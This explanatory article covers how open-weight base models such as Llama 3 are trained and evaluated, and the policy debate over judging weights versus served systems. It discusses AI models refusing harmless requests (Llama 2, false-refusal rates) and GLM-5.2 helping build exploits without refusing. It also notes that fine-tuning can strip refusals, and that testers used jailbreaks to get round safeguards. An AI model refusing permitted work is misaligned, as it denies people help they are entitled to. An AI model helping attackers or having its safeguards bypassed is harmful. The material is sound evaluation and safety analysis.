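# Evaluating open-weight base models: Llama 3 and other models released for others to build on

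## From pre-trained weights to a product

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Meta released its Llama 3 language models this way in 2024 so that other people could build on them. Llama 3 is a foundation model, which means that its developer trained it on broad data and meant it to be adapted to many uses.

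Llama 3 and similar models are awkward to evaluate because they are released for others to build on. Meta tested the Llama 3 weights before releasing them, but the public often uses products in which another developer has trained the weights further and connected them to filters and other software. Whether a result on the released weights still holds for the product depends on those changes.

### Pre-training

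A language model starts out as a machine for predicting text. The developer cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have got a higher one. For a text of tokens t₁ to tₙ, pre-training lowers the sum

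L = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to token j in light of all the tokens before it. The sum would be zero if the model predicted every token with certainty. To produce text, the computer draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports that Meta ran this procedure over 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. About half of the tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, and 8% text in a range of languages. Meta filtered out websites likely to contain unsafe content, adult material or a lot of personal data. A fine-tuner, meaning anyone who trains released weights further, inherits all these choices and has little hope of redoing them. Even the two smaller models released in April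 2024 took 7.7 million GPU hours in total to train, according to Meta's model card (the fact sheet that accompanies a model).

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Suppose someone types "How do I get limescale out of a kettle?" On the web, a question like this often opens a forum post, so a base model may well continue with "I've tried scrubbing but the white stuff won't shift. Any ideas?" An instruct model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions, would answer with directions to boil water and vinegar in the kettle, wait, and rinse. The base model may also have learned the vinegar method. If the prompt is instead "To get limescale out of a kettle, first", its most likely continuation is a set of directions.

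People who work with base models therefore write the beginning of the document they want. Meta's researchers gave the original Llama of 2023 an introductory line and the words "Dear recruiter", and it wrote a job reference for a dragon feeder in the right style, with blanks for the applicant's name. The sample code for the Llama 3 base model uses the same approach. It sends only the text "Once upon a time," and requests up to 512 more tokens.

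### Post-training

The Llama Team write that the pre-trained model "does not yet follow instructions". Post-training is the later stage that teaches it to do so. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) describes several rounds of post-training, each with the same steps. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the next-token procedure on example prompts with good answers. Rejection sampling has the model write several answers to one prompt and keeps the best as new training material. Direct preference optimisation takes pairs of answers, one better than the other, and adjusts the weights to make the better one more probable relative to the worse, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

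Meta fine-tuned the April 2024 models on public instruction datasets and more than 10 million human-annotated examples. By July, language models were generating the vast majority of the example answers.

Meta also did its safety work on Llama 3 during post-training, apart from filtering the pre-training text. This is the stage where the model learns to refuse dangerous requests, so a person who downloads the base weights gets none of that training.

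Sources differ on how much of an assistant's ability comes from post-training. The Llama Team credit it with new capabilities such as tool use, and with strong gains in coding and reasoning. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, cite research in which reinforcement learning (training by reward) mostly increased how often a model produced solutions that the base model could already produce occasionally. They also report that base models score near zero on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that a model must fix by operating tools over many steps. The base models cannot reliably write a well-formed tool command, so they never get as far as the bug. If both findings hold, a base model can have much of a skill and still score near zero on a test of it.

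Pre-training and post-training have also become less distinct than they appear in the Llama 3 paper. Even Meta's own pre-training in 2024 ended with a phase that gave extra weight to high-quality code and mathematics. According to the business news site Verdict, Meta describes three phases of training for Muse Glimmer, a smaller model from August 2026. Pre-training taught the model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, mid-training added longer texts with records of AI agents at work and more detailed reasoning, and post-training came last. A version saved after mid-training would still count as a base model because Meta had not yet trained it to follow instructions, but it would already have been trained on a good deal of text in which an AI system follows them.

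### From instruct weights to Meta AI

Meta built Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, on Llama 3. *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024) describes what it added. Meta trained the model further, using reward models (models that score answers) for safety and for helpfulness. It also wrote guidelines for particular topics. For example, when asked about a disputed policy, the assistant should summarise the main views instead of offering its own. Outside the weights, Meta added classifiers that check each prompt, and each answer before the user sees it, so a question about how to steal money from one's boss triggers a filter as well as the model's own safety training. Users can rate answers, and Meta uses the ratings in further training. Meta had already red-teamed Llama 3, which means having people try to make it misbehave, and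 it did the same for the finished product.

On that account, the model inside Meta AI was never quite the file that Meta put up for download.

The files themselves came out in two batches. On 18 April 2024 Meta released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each as a base and an instruct version. On 23 July it released the 405-billion model along with upgraded versions of the two smaller ones, again with a base and an instruct version of each, which makes ten sets of weights in all. The July models bear the name Llama 3.1 and can take in texts of 128,000 tokens, against 8,000 for the April ones. The Llama Team's paper calls them "Llama 3" for short, and every result in it belongs to the July models. A score for "Llama 3 8B" may therefore come from any of four different files, and it pays to check which. (Llama 3.2 and 3.3 followed before the end of the year.)

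Three quite different things go by the one name:

| Object | What it consists of | Example | Who controls its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open base weights | Parameters after pre-training | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, through the training text; after download, whoever holds the file |
| Open instruct weights | Parameters after Meta's post-training | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Meta, through post-training; after download, whoever holds the file |
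| Served system | A model with its filters, standing instructions, monitoring and account rules | Meta AI | The provider, which can change any part at any time |

On the day of the July release, people in the United States could download the base or instruct version of the 405-billion-parameter model, or ask it questions on WhatsApp. If the WhatsApp assistant refused to answer, users couldn't tell whether the refusal came from the weights or from a filter. If the downloaded instruct model refuses when run without any other software around it, the refusal comes from the weights. The base model has not been trained to refuse, though it may wander off the subject.

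The company that serves a model doesn't have to be the one that developed it. More than 25 partner companies, several of them cloud providers, offered services for Llama 3.1 from the first day. A company that hosts the instruct weights decides which filters to put around them, so two services labeled "Llama 3.1" can behave differently.

### Where builders start

Many builders have good reason to start with the instruct weights rather than the base weights. A firm that wants a hotel booking assistant would have to teach a base model to hold a conversation before teaching it anything about hotels. An instruct model can already hold a conversation, and the firm can train it further just as well.

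Muse Glimmer, a post-trained model with 30 billion parameters, shows how little hardware fine-tuning now needs. Hugging Face, which runs the site where most developers share their weights, lists the requirements in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Retraining every parameter on example answers takes eight high-end GPUs. One GPU is enough with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added numbers. Both methods start from a model that already contains Meta's safety training, and both can change that training along with everything else.

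Meta and many news reports call Llama open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, disputes this because Llama's licence forbids some uses. "Open weights" means only that the parameters are available to download, whatever the licence terms and whether or not the developer shares its training data and code.

### How things stand in late 2026

Llama 3 is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, an entry in the research institute's index of model capability, ranks the model second of 67 at its release and 169th of 248 today. The Llama line ended with Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, each in base and instruct versions. It also announced a much larger third model, Behemoth, but never released it.

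According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta then turned to closed models after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Muse Spark replaced Llama in Meta's chatbots in April 2026, and outside developers could reach it only through Meta's own interface. On 10 August, Meta released open weights again with Muse Glimmer, which it had distilled from Muse Spark by training it on the larger model's outputs. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, the researcher Raschka called it Meta's first open-weight language model since Llama.

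A much bigger release followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active for any one token. Meta gave the open version additional safety post-training because open weights raise concerns of their own, so the download differs from the Muse Spark 1.2 that Meta serves. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the announcement from the makers of the training software Meta recommends for the model, is therefore slightly inaccurate. Meta's strongest models, Muse Wonder, remain available only through its services, according to a report in Arabic, Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

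With Llama 3 and Llama 4, anyone could have both the pre-trained and post-trained weights. Meta is publishing weights again, but its Muse Spark Open announcement offers a post-trained model, invites developers to tune it further, and doesn't mention a pre-trained one. The card for the compressed edition, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, refers readers to a "base repo", meaning the folder with the uncompressed files of the same post-trained model. The term is easy to misread because "base" in the labels on such sites can mean the version before post-training, before compression or before somebody else's fine-tuning.

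Other developers do still publish base checkpoints, a checkpoint being a saved copy of the weights from some point in training. Yu and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company Nvidia, tested ten public ones in October 2026:

- Nvidia's Nemotron 3, in three sizes (Nano, Super and Ultra)
- DeepSeek V4, in two (Flash and Pro)
- one each from Alibaba (Qwen 3.5), Moonshot AI (Kimi K2), Zhipu (GLM-4.5-Air), Tencent (Hy3-Preview) and Google (Gemma 4)

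Five of the seven developers are Chinese. The list is a research sample, not a complete list, and some of its models are older. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5-Air date from 2025. For other parts of the same study, the researchers used the newer Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in post-trained form, so it is unclear whether Moonshot and Zhipu have published base versions of their latest models.

Anyone with the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B can run the same test on both to see what Meta's post-training changed, including refusals. For Muse Spark Open, outsiders have only the post-trained weights. They can measure how the model behaves now and train it to behave differently, but they have no earlier version to compare it with.

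## Why released weights are judged differently from a served chatbot

Suppose a hospital and a publisher of crime novels download the same open weights. The hospital wants an assistant that never guesses at a drug dose, while the publisher wants help writing a convincing poisoning scene. No single level of caution will suit both, and both will probably change the model before anyone else uses it.

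Cases like this are the main reason for holding released weights to a different standard from a chatbot such as Meta AI. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a model's output does harm depends on what someone uses it for, and on the software and people around the model.
2. A foundation model has no single use.
3. The right amount of caution differs from one use to another.
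4. Therefore evaluators should judge the finished system, rather than the weights, for safe behaviour.

### The argument from intended use

Safety engineers outside AI assess a self-driving car for stated conditions, such as a road layout, a speed limit and a kind of weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. Most safety work on frontier language models is "upstream" in the paper's terms. It assesses whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, without specifying an application.

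The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in early 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse legitimate emails too, including marketing emails.

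They make the same point about biology. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would need to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse to help anyone who works in bioengineering. Building a model that nobody can misuse, they write, is like building "a computer that can't be used for bad things". They would put most defences where an attacker uses the output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which catch a bad link whether a person or a model wrote the message.

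Meta relies on the other two premises. Its card for the April 2024 models describes the base versions as adaptable to a variety of text-generation tasks and states that foundation models are "not designed to meet every developer preference on safety levels". The card for the July models describes them as "not designed to be deployed in isolation". Meta expects whoever builds the application to test it, tune it and put filters around it, and published a Responsible Use Guide explaining how.

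The position is convenient for Meta because it leaves part of the work to others, but the opposite view is convenient too. Narayanan and Kapoor think the belief that a model itself can be safe persists because everyone would benefit if it were true. Companies could certify a model before release, researchers could treat safety as a technical problem, and courts would know whom to blame.

The argument is strong as a claim about everyday behaviour, and Meta's own experience supports it. Developers complained that Llama 2 refused harmless requests, and Meta tuned Llama 3 to refuse them less often. In the Llama 3 model card, Meta acknowledges that some trade-off between helpfulness and alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends) is probably unavoidable, and leaves builders to decide how to balance the two.

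### What the argument leaves out

The conclusion assumes that somebody builds a finished system, but many people never do. The Hugging Face page for Meta's 8-billion-parameter base model shows 1.5 million downloads in a month. That count doesn't separate firms building products from hobbyists or automated scripts, but the same page gives two commands that install the serving software and start the base model without any filter.

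At least one government evaluator, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats the bare model as the realistic case. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI added no filters because a person hosting the model would run it that way. For such a person, the weights are very nearly the finished system, so the user gets the model's default behaviour.

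A developer also cannot recall weights after releasing them. If Meta's WhatsApp assistant gives out dangerous advice, the company can fix it for every user by changing the filter or replacing the model. To fix the same fault in the Llama 3 weights, it has to publish a better version and rely on people to switch. Meta's licence lets the company terminate a user's rights, after which the user must delete the model, but Meta cannot see whether a private computer still holds a copy.

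Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count monitoring as a notable potential advantage of closed models. A provider can review the hundreds of queries an account has sent, which makes misuse much easier to judge than it is from a single request about emails or cell cultures. The provider can also suspend the account, and the threat of prosecution may deter some people. They add that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring works. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to watch for misuse and report it. That rule would cover the cloud companies that serve Llama, but not someone running it on their own hardware.

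These facts pull in two directions, depending on what the evaluator is looking for.

Evaluators can reasonably hold a released model to a laxer standard than a chatbot on default behavior, such as how readily it swears, how it handles a disputed policy, and whether it will write a murder scene. Builders want different things, and those who dislike a default can change it with modest effort. A chatbot's behavior has to be right for the person using it now.

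For dangerous capabilities, however, released weights should face a stricter standard than a served chatbot. Suppose a model can find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write a working attack. If the model is served as a chatbot, the developer can add filters, enforce account rules and shut it off. If the weights are released, the developer can't monitor users or take the weights back, and the people most likely to misuse the model have no reason to add filters. They also have a strong reason to remove its refusals, which they can do by fine-tuning, so a refusal in the released weights is weak reassurance. OpenAI therefore trained its open-weight gpt-oss models towards harm and measured the result.

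"Judge the system, not the weights" is good advice for behaviour that builders can correct, but poor advice for abilities that attackers will look for. *AI safety is not a model property* partly allows for this by making exceptions for memorised copyrighted text and for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. The paper first listed non-consensual intimate images too, but dropped the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented, so it can only refuse all intimate images or none. It still considers a blanket refusal of nudes worthwhile and says developers can try to enforce it in the model, "at least for closed models", but anyone who has a copy of open weights can undo that refusal.

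*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that many safety measures belong at the level of the system or its deployment, but objects to making this a blanket rule. It argues that some measures work best inside the model, so someone has to decide case by case where each measure belongs. That seems right, especially for open weights. For instance, only the original developer can filter dangerous material out of the pre-training text.

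The disagreement also affects who should do the testing. Narayanan and Kapoor see no point in asking whether anyone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They want red teams to build the strongest attack they can with the model, as early warning for the people who will have to defend against it. A developer has little incentive to do this well, and may prefer not to know what its model can do. If it finds that the model can run a hacking campaign and has no way to prevent that, it must either hold the model back or admit that it is knowingly releasing a tool for attackers. They therefore want outsiders to lead the work, though they warn that outsiders have funders and interests of their own.

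### Llama 3 with and without its filter

Evaluators can go wrong by comparing one company's weights with another company's service. They usually summarize such comparisons with the violation rate, which is the share of answers that break a safety policy, and the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A developer can reduce either rate to zero by making the other much worse. For example, a model that refuses every request never violates a policy, but it also refuses every harmless request.

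Adding a filter moves both figures in a predictable way. Let V be the violation rate of the bare weights and F their false refusal rate. Suppose the filter blocks a share c of the violating answers, and also wrongly blocks a share b of the harmless exchanges that the weights would have handled. For the system as a whole,

V(system) = V × (1 − c)

F(system) = F + b × (1 − F)

Adding a filter that can only block answers never raises the violation rate or lowers the false refusal rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's weights have a violation rate of 10% and a false refusal rate of 3%. With a filter that catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly blocks 4% of the good ones, the system violates the policy 2% of the time and refuses 6.9% of harmless requests. If a rival's filtered chatbot scores 3% and 5%, the bare weights look more than three times as dangerous as the rival. With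 the filter, and without any retraining, the same weights look safer than the rival but refuse more harmless requests.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports safety tests of the 405-billion-parameter instruct model with and without Llama Guard, a separate model that Meta released for screening prompts and answers. Meta compared Llama 3 with two competing systems that it reached through an API (an interface for sending requests to a provider's model) and with one open model that it hosted itself. With Llama Guard, Llama 3 was at least as safe as the two API systems by Meta's measure. Without it, Llama 3 broke the safety policy less often than the self-hosted model but refused more harmless requests.

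It is fair to compare systems with systems and bare models with bare models. Comparing the unfiltered Llama result with the API results sets a model alone against two complete products. The API systems may have had their own filters, and an outsider can't remove the effect of any such filters from the results.

The results are also limited evidence. Meta wrote the test prompts and the policy, and it kept the tests internal, so nobody outside the company can repeat them. Meta had also trained Llama to follow Meta's definition of a violation, so a rival model trained on a different policy would lose points where that policy differed from Meta's. The comparison is better evidence of how a filter changes Llama than of how Llama ranks against other models.

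A public benchmark avoids the secrecy of a private one, but its results can still mix models with the systems built around them. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests AI products with large numbers of adversarial prompts. A grade for "Llama" on such a benchmark means little until the reader knows whether the prompts went to the bare weights or to weights behind a filter.

### GLM-5.2 through an API and from a download

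Two organisations examined a more recent model, GLM-5.2, in 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It tested the closed American models through their providers' cloud services, in two configurations. For the capability tests, it used versions without system-level safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. For the safeguard tests, it used the public versions, including any special classifiers. GLM-5.2 had no added filter in either set of tests.

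The safeguard results therefore describe what a misuser would face, which is a filtered service for the American models and weights with no filters for Z.ai's. They don't show whether Z.ai or an American company did the more careful post-training, because the American results also reflect the filters.

GLM-5.2's answers depended heavily on how CAISI framed the request. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals). But it refused none of the ten tasks in another test, where it worked step by step towards an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). As with phishing, the problem is that legitimate security researchers do this work too, and without a stated motive the model had no grounds to refuse. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive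 questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks given to it by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. (Dual-use knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses.) The cyber benchmark was meant to measure ability, but Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish it and ended up measuring the model's safeguards instead.

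Whether such results apply to the downloadable weights depends on how the tester accessed the model and whether it refused or answered. A refusal through Z.ai's own API, like one from Meta's WhatsApp assistant, is weak evidence about the weights because a filter may have caused it. An answer is stronger evidence because the model produced it and no filter blocked it. So even if SaferAI used the API, its finding of no refusals still applies to the weights, provided that Z.ai serves the same weights it publishes and adds no instructions that make the model more permissive. Claude's refusals don't support a similar inference about its weights.

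CAISI warns that tests run against the API might give different results from its own, especially on security and safeguards. It did try to match Z.ai's service by running the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai appears to serve to its users, and it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

Neither test shows how GLM-5.2 behaves once somebody has removed its refusals. CAISI's safeguard results measure how easily a person can misuse the model by prompting alone, and CAISI calls them a lower bound because it left the model's own training intact.

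### Marginal risk

A stricter standard for dangerous capability has to specify roughly how much risk is acceptable. Any useful model can help someone do harm, so a standard of no risk would rule out every release, as well as search engines and chemistry textbooks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors proposed a different test in 2024. They ask for the marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible:

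marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Marginal risk takes existing defences into account. If email scanners stop a phishing message regardless of who wrote it, a model that writes phishing messages adds less risk than its fluency would suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the marginal risk of open models as low for automated detection of software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images.

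A model's estimated added risk depends mostly on the baseline it is compared with, and Meta's safety tests for Llama 3 used two. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, outside experts compared what people could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using web search. For cyber attacks, Meta compared Llama 3 with other models of equivalent coding ability. Web search is a steadier baseline than other models, which get stronger every few months.

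A study can use a sensible baseline and still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's early study of biological threats compared its model with the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it much better than earlier studies that had no such baseline. But it measured access to information, and they wanted to know whether AI helps anyone obtain the lab, reagents and equipment that a weapon also requires.

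Their low estimate for cyber risk was based on the open models of early 2024 and is now out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

CAISI's scores show how much the answer depends on the baseline. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CTF-Archive is a set of hard hacking puzzles, and the scores given for it are for its "Diamond" subset.

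| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) | System-level safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4 | 39.3 | None added |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | No result | 32 (estimated from part of the set) | None added |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1 | 48.4 | Switched off |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7 | 70.5 | Switched off |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2 | 65.6 | Switched off |

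GLM-5.2 scores about seven points higher on the puzzles than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone could already download. It seems to add nothing compared with the three closed models, which do better on both tests, but the public can't use those models with the safeguards off, as they were tested. SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 suggests how much of their ability an ordinary account holder would fail to reach.

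The fair baseline for judging the risk a release adds is what an attacker could have obtained without it. That includes the full capabilities of older open models, but only those capabilities of closed models that an attacker could reach through a jailbreak or a stolen account. An open model can therefore add real risk even when it is months behind the best closed models, so the existence of a stronger closed model is a poor defence of a release.

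### The rising baseline

Marginal risk has a weakness when developers apply it one release at a time. Each new model joins the baseline for the next. Write R₀ for the risk before any of the releases and Rₖ for the risk after the k-th. The marginal risk of release k is Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁, and over n releases the sum collapses:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

If a rule allows any release that adds less than 5 units of risk, ten releases can add almost 50 without any developer breaking the rule. A single company can make all ten, because each new model is compared with what already exists, including the company's own last model.

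Z.ai's next model shows that fine-tuning alone can make a model riskier to release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, training it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai judged the model risky enough to delay releasing its weights.

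GLM-5.2, the starting point for that model, had been on Hugging Face since June. Other people would still have needed Z.ai's training tasks, skill and computing power to build the later model from it, and few have all three. Even so, an assessment of GLM-5.2 as released would have missed part of what its release made possible.

The simplest good argument for the marginal standard is that it reflects the choice developers actually face. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding the next one protects nobody and deprives researchers and small firms of a useful tool. A rule that ignored existing models would penalize a developer just for releasing second.

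Defences also improve between releases, so more capable models don't necessarily bring more risk. Defenders can use the same open model to find flaws in their own systems and fix them before attackers exploit them. Security professionals have long debated whether to publish attack tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that they have generally concluded it is better for everyone to have the tools than for only attackers to have them. How true this is depends on how quickly people patch. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

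Fixing the baseline at some past date would stop it from drifting, but it would also blame the latest developer for risk that others had added. It would be sensible to use both baselines. The moving one suits a developer deciding on a single release, and the fixed one suits a government judging whether all the releases together have gone too far. Because no single developer can be held responsible for the combined effect, a series of individually defensible releases can still lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen.

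AISI's more practical measure is how many months open models lag behind closed ones. If open models reach a given level of hacking skill four months after closed ones, software makers with access to the closed models have about four months to find and patch the vulnerabilities that open models will soon be able to exploit. A developer can lengthen that period by staging its release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of access, with a model's openness based on a risk assessment rather than ideology or commercial pressure.

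Z.ai did a small version of this with GLM-5.3. Axios reports that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. During that time, Z.ai could still monitor use, change the safeguards or call off the release. After publishing the weights, it would lose all three options for any copies people downloaded.

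## How base models are scored

You can test a chatbot's knowledge of geology by asking what the Earth's core is made of, but a base model may just continue with four more quiz questions. Its replies are therefore a poor measure of what it learned in pre-training. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "generation gap".

Marking would be hard even if the model did reply. "Iron", "mostly iron" and "an iron-nickel alloy" are all acceptable answers, but a program that accepts only "iron" would reject the other two. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem of evaluation in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are what is being tested. The usual workaround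 is multiple choice, which has a fixed set of options and one right answer, so a computer can mark it.

### The few-shot prompt

Evaluators test a base model with few-shot prompting, in which they give it the beginning of a document to continue. The document contains several questions of the same kind as the test question, each followed by "Answer:" and the right answer. It ends with the test question and "Answer:" with nothing after it, so the most natural continuation is an answer in the same form.

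Evaluators most often use five worked examples. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), the best-known test of this kind, provides them. It has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from US history to computer science. Other tests have no fixed set, and evaluators have used anything from none to 25. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, recommends five hand-picked examples whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. If four of the five answers were A, the model might continue that pattern instead of answering the question.

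Even with examples, a model may not follow the answer format. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that evaluators then count the answer as wrong, even if the model knew it. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a question on which a model gives the correct letter a higher probability than the other three, but gives the word "Zygote" an even higher one. An evaluator who reads the model's text marks it wrong, while one who compares only the probabilities of the four letters marks it right.

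### Scoring by probability

Most tests of base models therefore don't require the model to write anything. In log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator puts each option after the prompt in turn and computes how probable the model finds it. For a prompt x and an option a made up of tokens a₁ to aₘ, the score is

ℓ(a) = Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

An option's score is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to that option's tokens, which is the pre-training loss summed over those tokens alone, with the sign reversed. The evaluator counts the option with the highest score as the model's answer.

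Scoring answers by their total log-probability favors short answers, because each extra token has a probability below one and so lowers the total. Suppose option A has a log-probability of −6 over 3 tokens and option B has −8 over 8 tokens. The raw sum picks A, which is about seven times as probable as B under the model (e² ≈ 7.4). Dividing by the number of tokens gives −2 for A and −1 for B, so the per-token average picks B. If B is correct, the same model gets the question wrong under the raw sum and right under the per-token average.

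Evaluators have two other common corrections. Character normalisation divides by the number of characters instead of tokens, and was the default in Meta's papers on the first two Llama generations. The other correction, called pointwise mutual information or PMI, asks how much the question raised the probability of the answer:

PMI(a) = log p(a | question) − log p(a | "Answer:")

Suppose A is a rare technical term with a log-probability of −11 without the question, and B is a string of ordinary words with a log-probability of −10. The question raises A's log-probability by 5 and B's by only 2, so A again has the higher PMI score.

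Gu and colleagues tried the different rules on 15 base models and chose one for each test. They use PMI where the right answer tends to be an unusual phrase, such as "whirlpool bath" where most people would write "bathtub". Character normalisation suits tests whose answers vary in length. They apply no correction to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Dividing by characters slightly improves some models' scores there, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

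On most tests, the chosen rule came close to the best rule for each model, so the choice of correction usually changes the overall score much less than it changes the result on a single question. The format of the questions affects the score far more than the choice of correction does.

### Letters or full answers

In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. In the full-answer format, often called cloze, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the answer texts. For example, one school science question in *OLMES* asks whether the Earth's core is mainly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the lettered format, the model has to connect iron with "B", while in cloze the evaluator checks how probable "iron" is after "Answer:". Cloze can't handle an option such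 as "none of the above", which makes sense only when the prompt lists the other options.

Weak models do better with the cloze format, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the text of each answer, while strong models do better when choosing an answer by its letter. Biderman and colleagues tested several base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, without worked examples. Most of the questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

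| Base model | Full answers (%) | Letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 |

When models are scored on the full text of each answer (the cloze format), Mistral-7B is ten points ahead of Falcon-7B. When they are scored on answer letters, it is more than 46 points ahead, because Falcon does no better than chance. Falcon's cloze score shows that it can answer some science questions, so its failure with letters comes from the test format.

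Models seem to learn to answer by letter during pre-training. Gu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, on MMLU in both formats throughout its training. The lettered score stayed at chance until the model had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, then rose above the cloze score, which levelled off.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, released in April 2024, scored 78.6% on ARC-Challenge in Meta's model card and 60.2% on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Both tests used 25 worked examples, but Meta scored the model's choice of answer letter, while the leaderboard scored the full text of the answers. The older Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% on the leaderboard, about the same as Llama 3 8B, but 11 points lower than Llama 3 8B when both were tested with letters.

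A model may be biased towards the letter "A", whichever option it labels. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by rotating the options through the positions and combining the probabilities before choosing an answer.

### Bits per byte

Multiple choice doesn't suit every task. A programming problem has no natural list of wrong answers, and a small base model may fail every problem in a set, which leaves the evaluator with a row of zeros. A measure called bits per byte gets round this by scoring only how probable the model finds a known correct solution:

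BPB = −(1/|B|) × Σⱼ log₂ p(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

Here |B| is the length of the solution in bytes, and a letter of plain English takes one byte. A lower score is better, and a model that guessed every byte at random would score 8 bits per byte. Option B in the earlier example had a natural log-probability of −8, which is 11.5 bits. If its text is 32 characters long, it scores 0.36 bits per byte.

Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even when they split text into different tokens, because the number of bytes in a text is the same for every model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a Llama 3 token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, against 3.17 for Llama 2. A thousand characters therefore come to about 254 tokens for Llama 3 and 315 for Llama 2, so an average per token would divide by different numbers for the same text.

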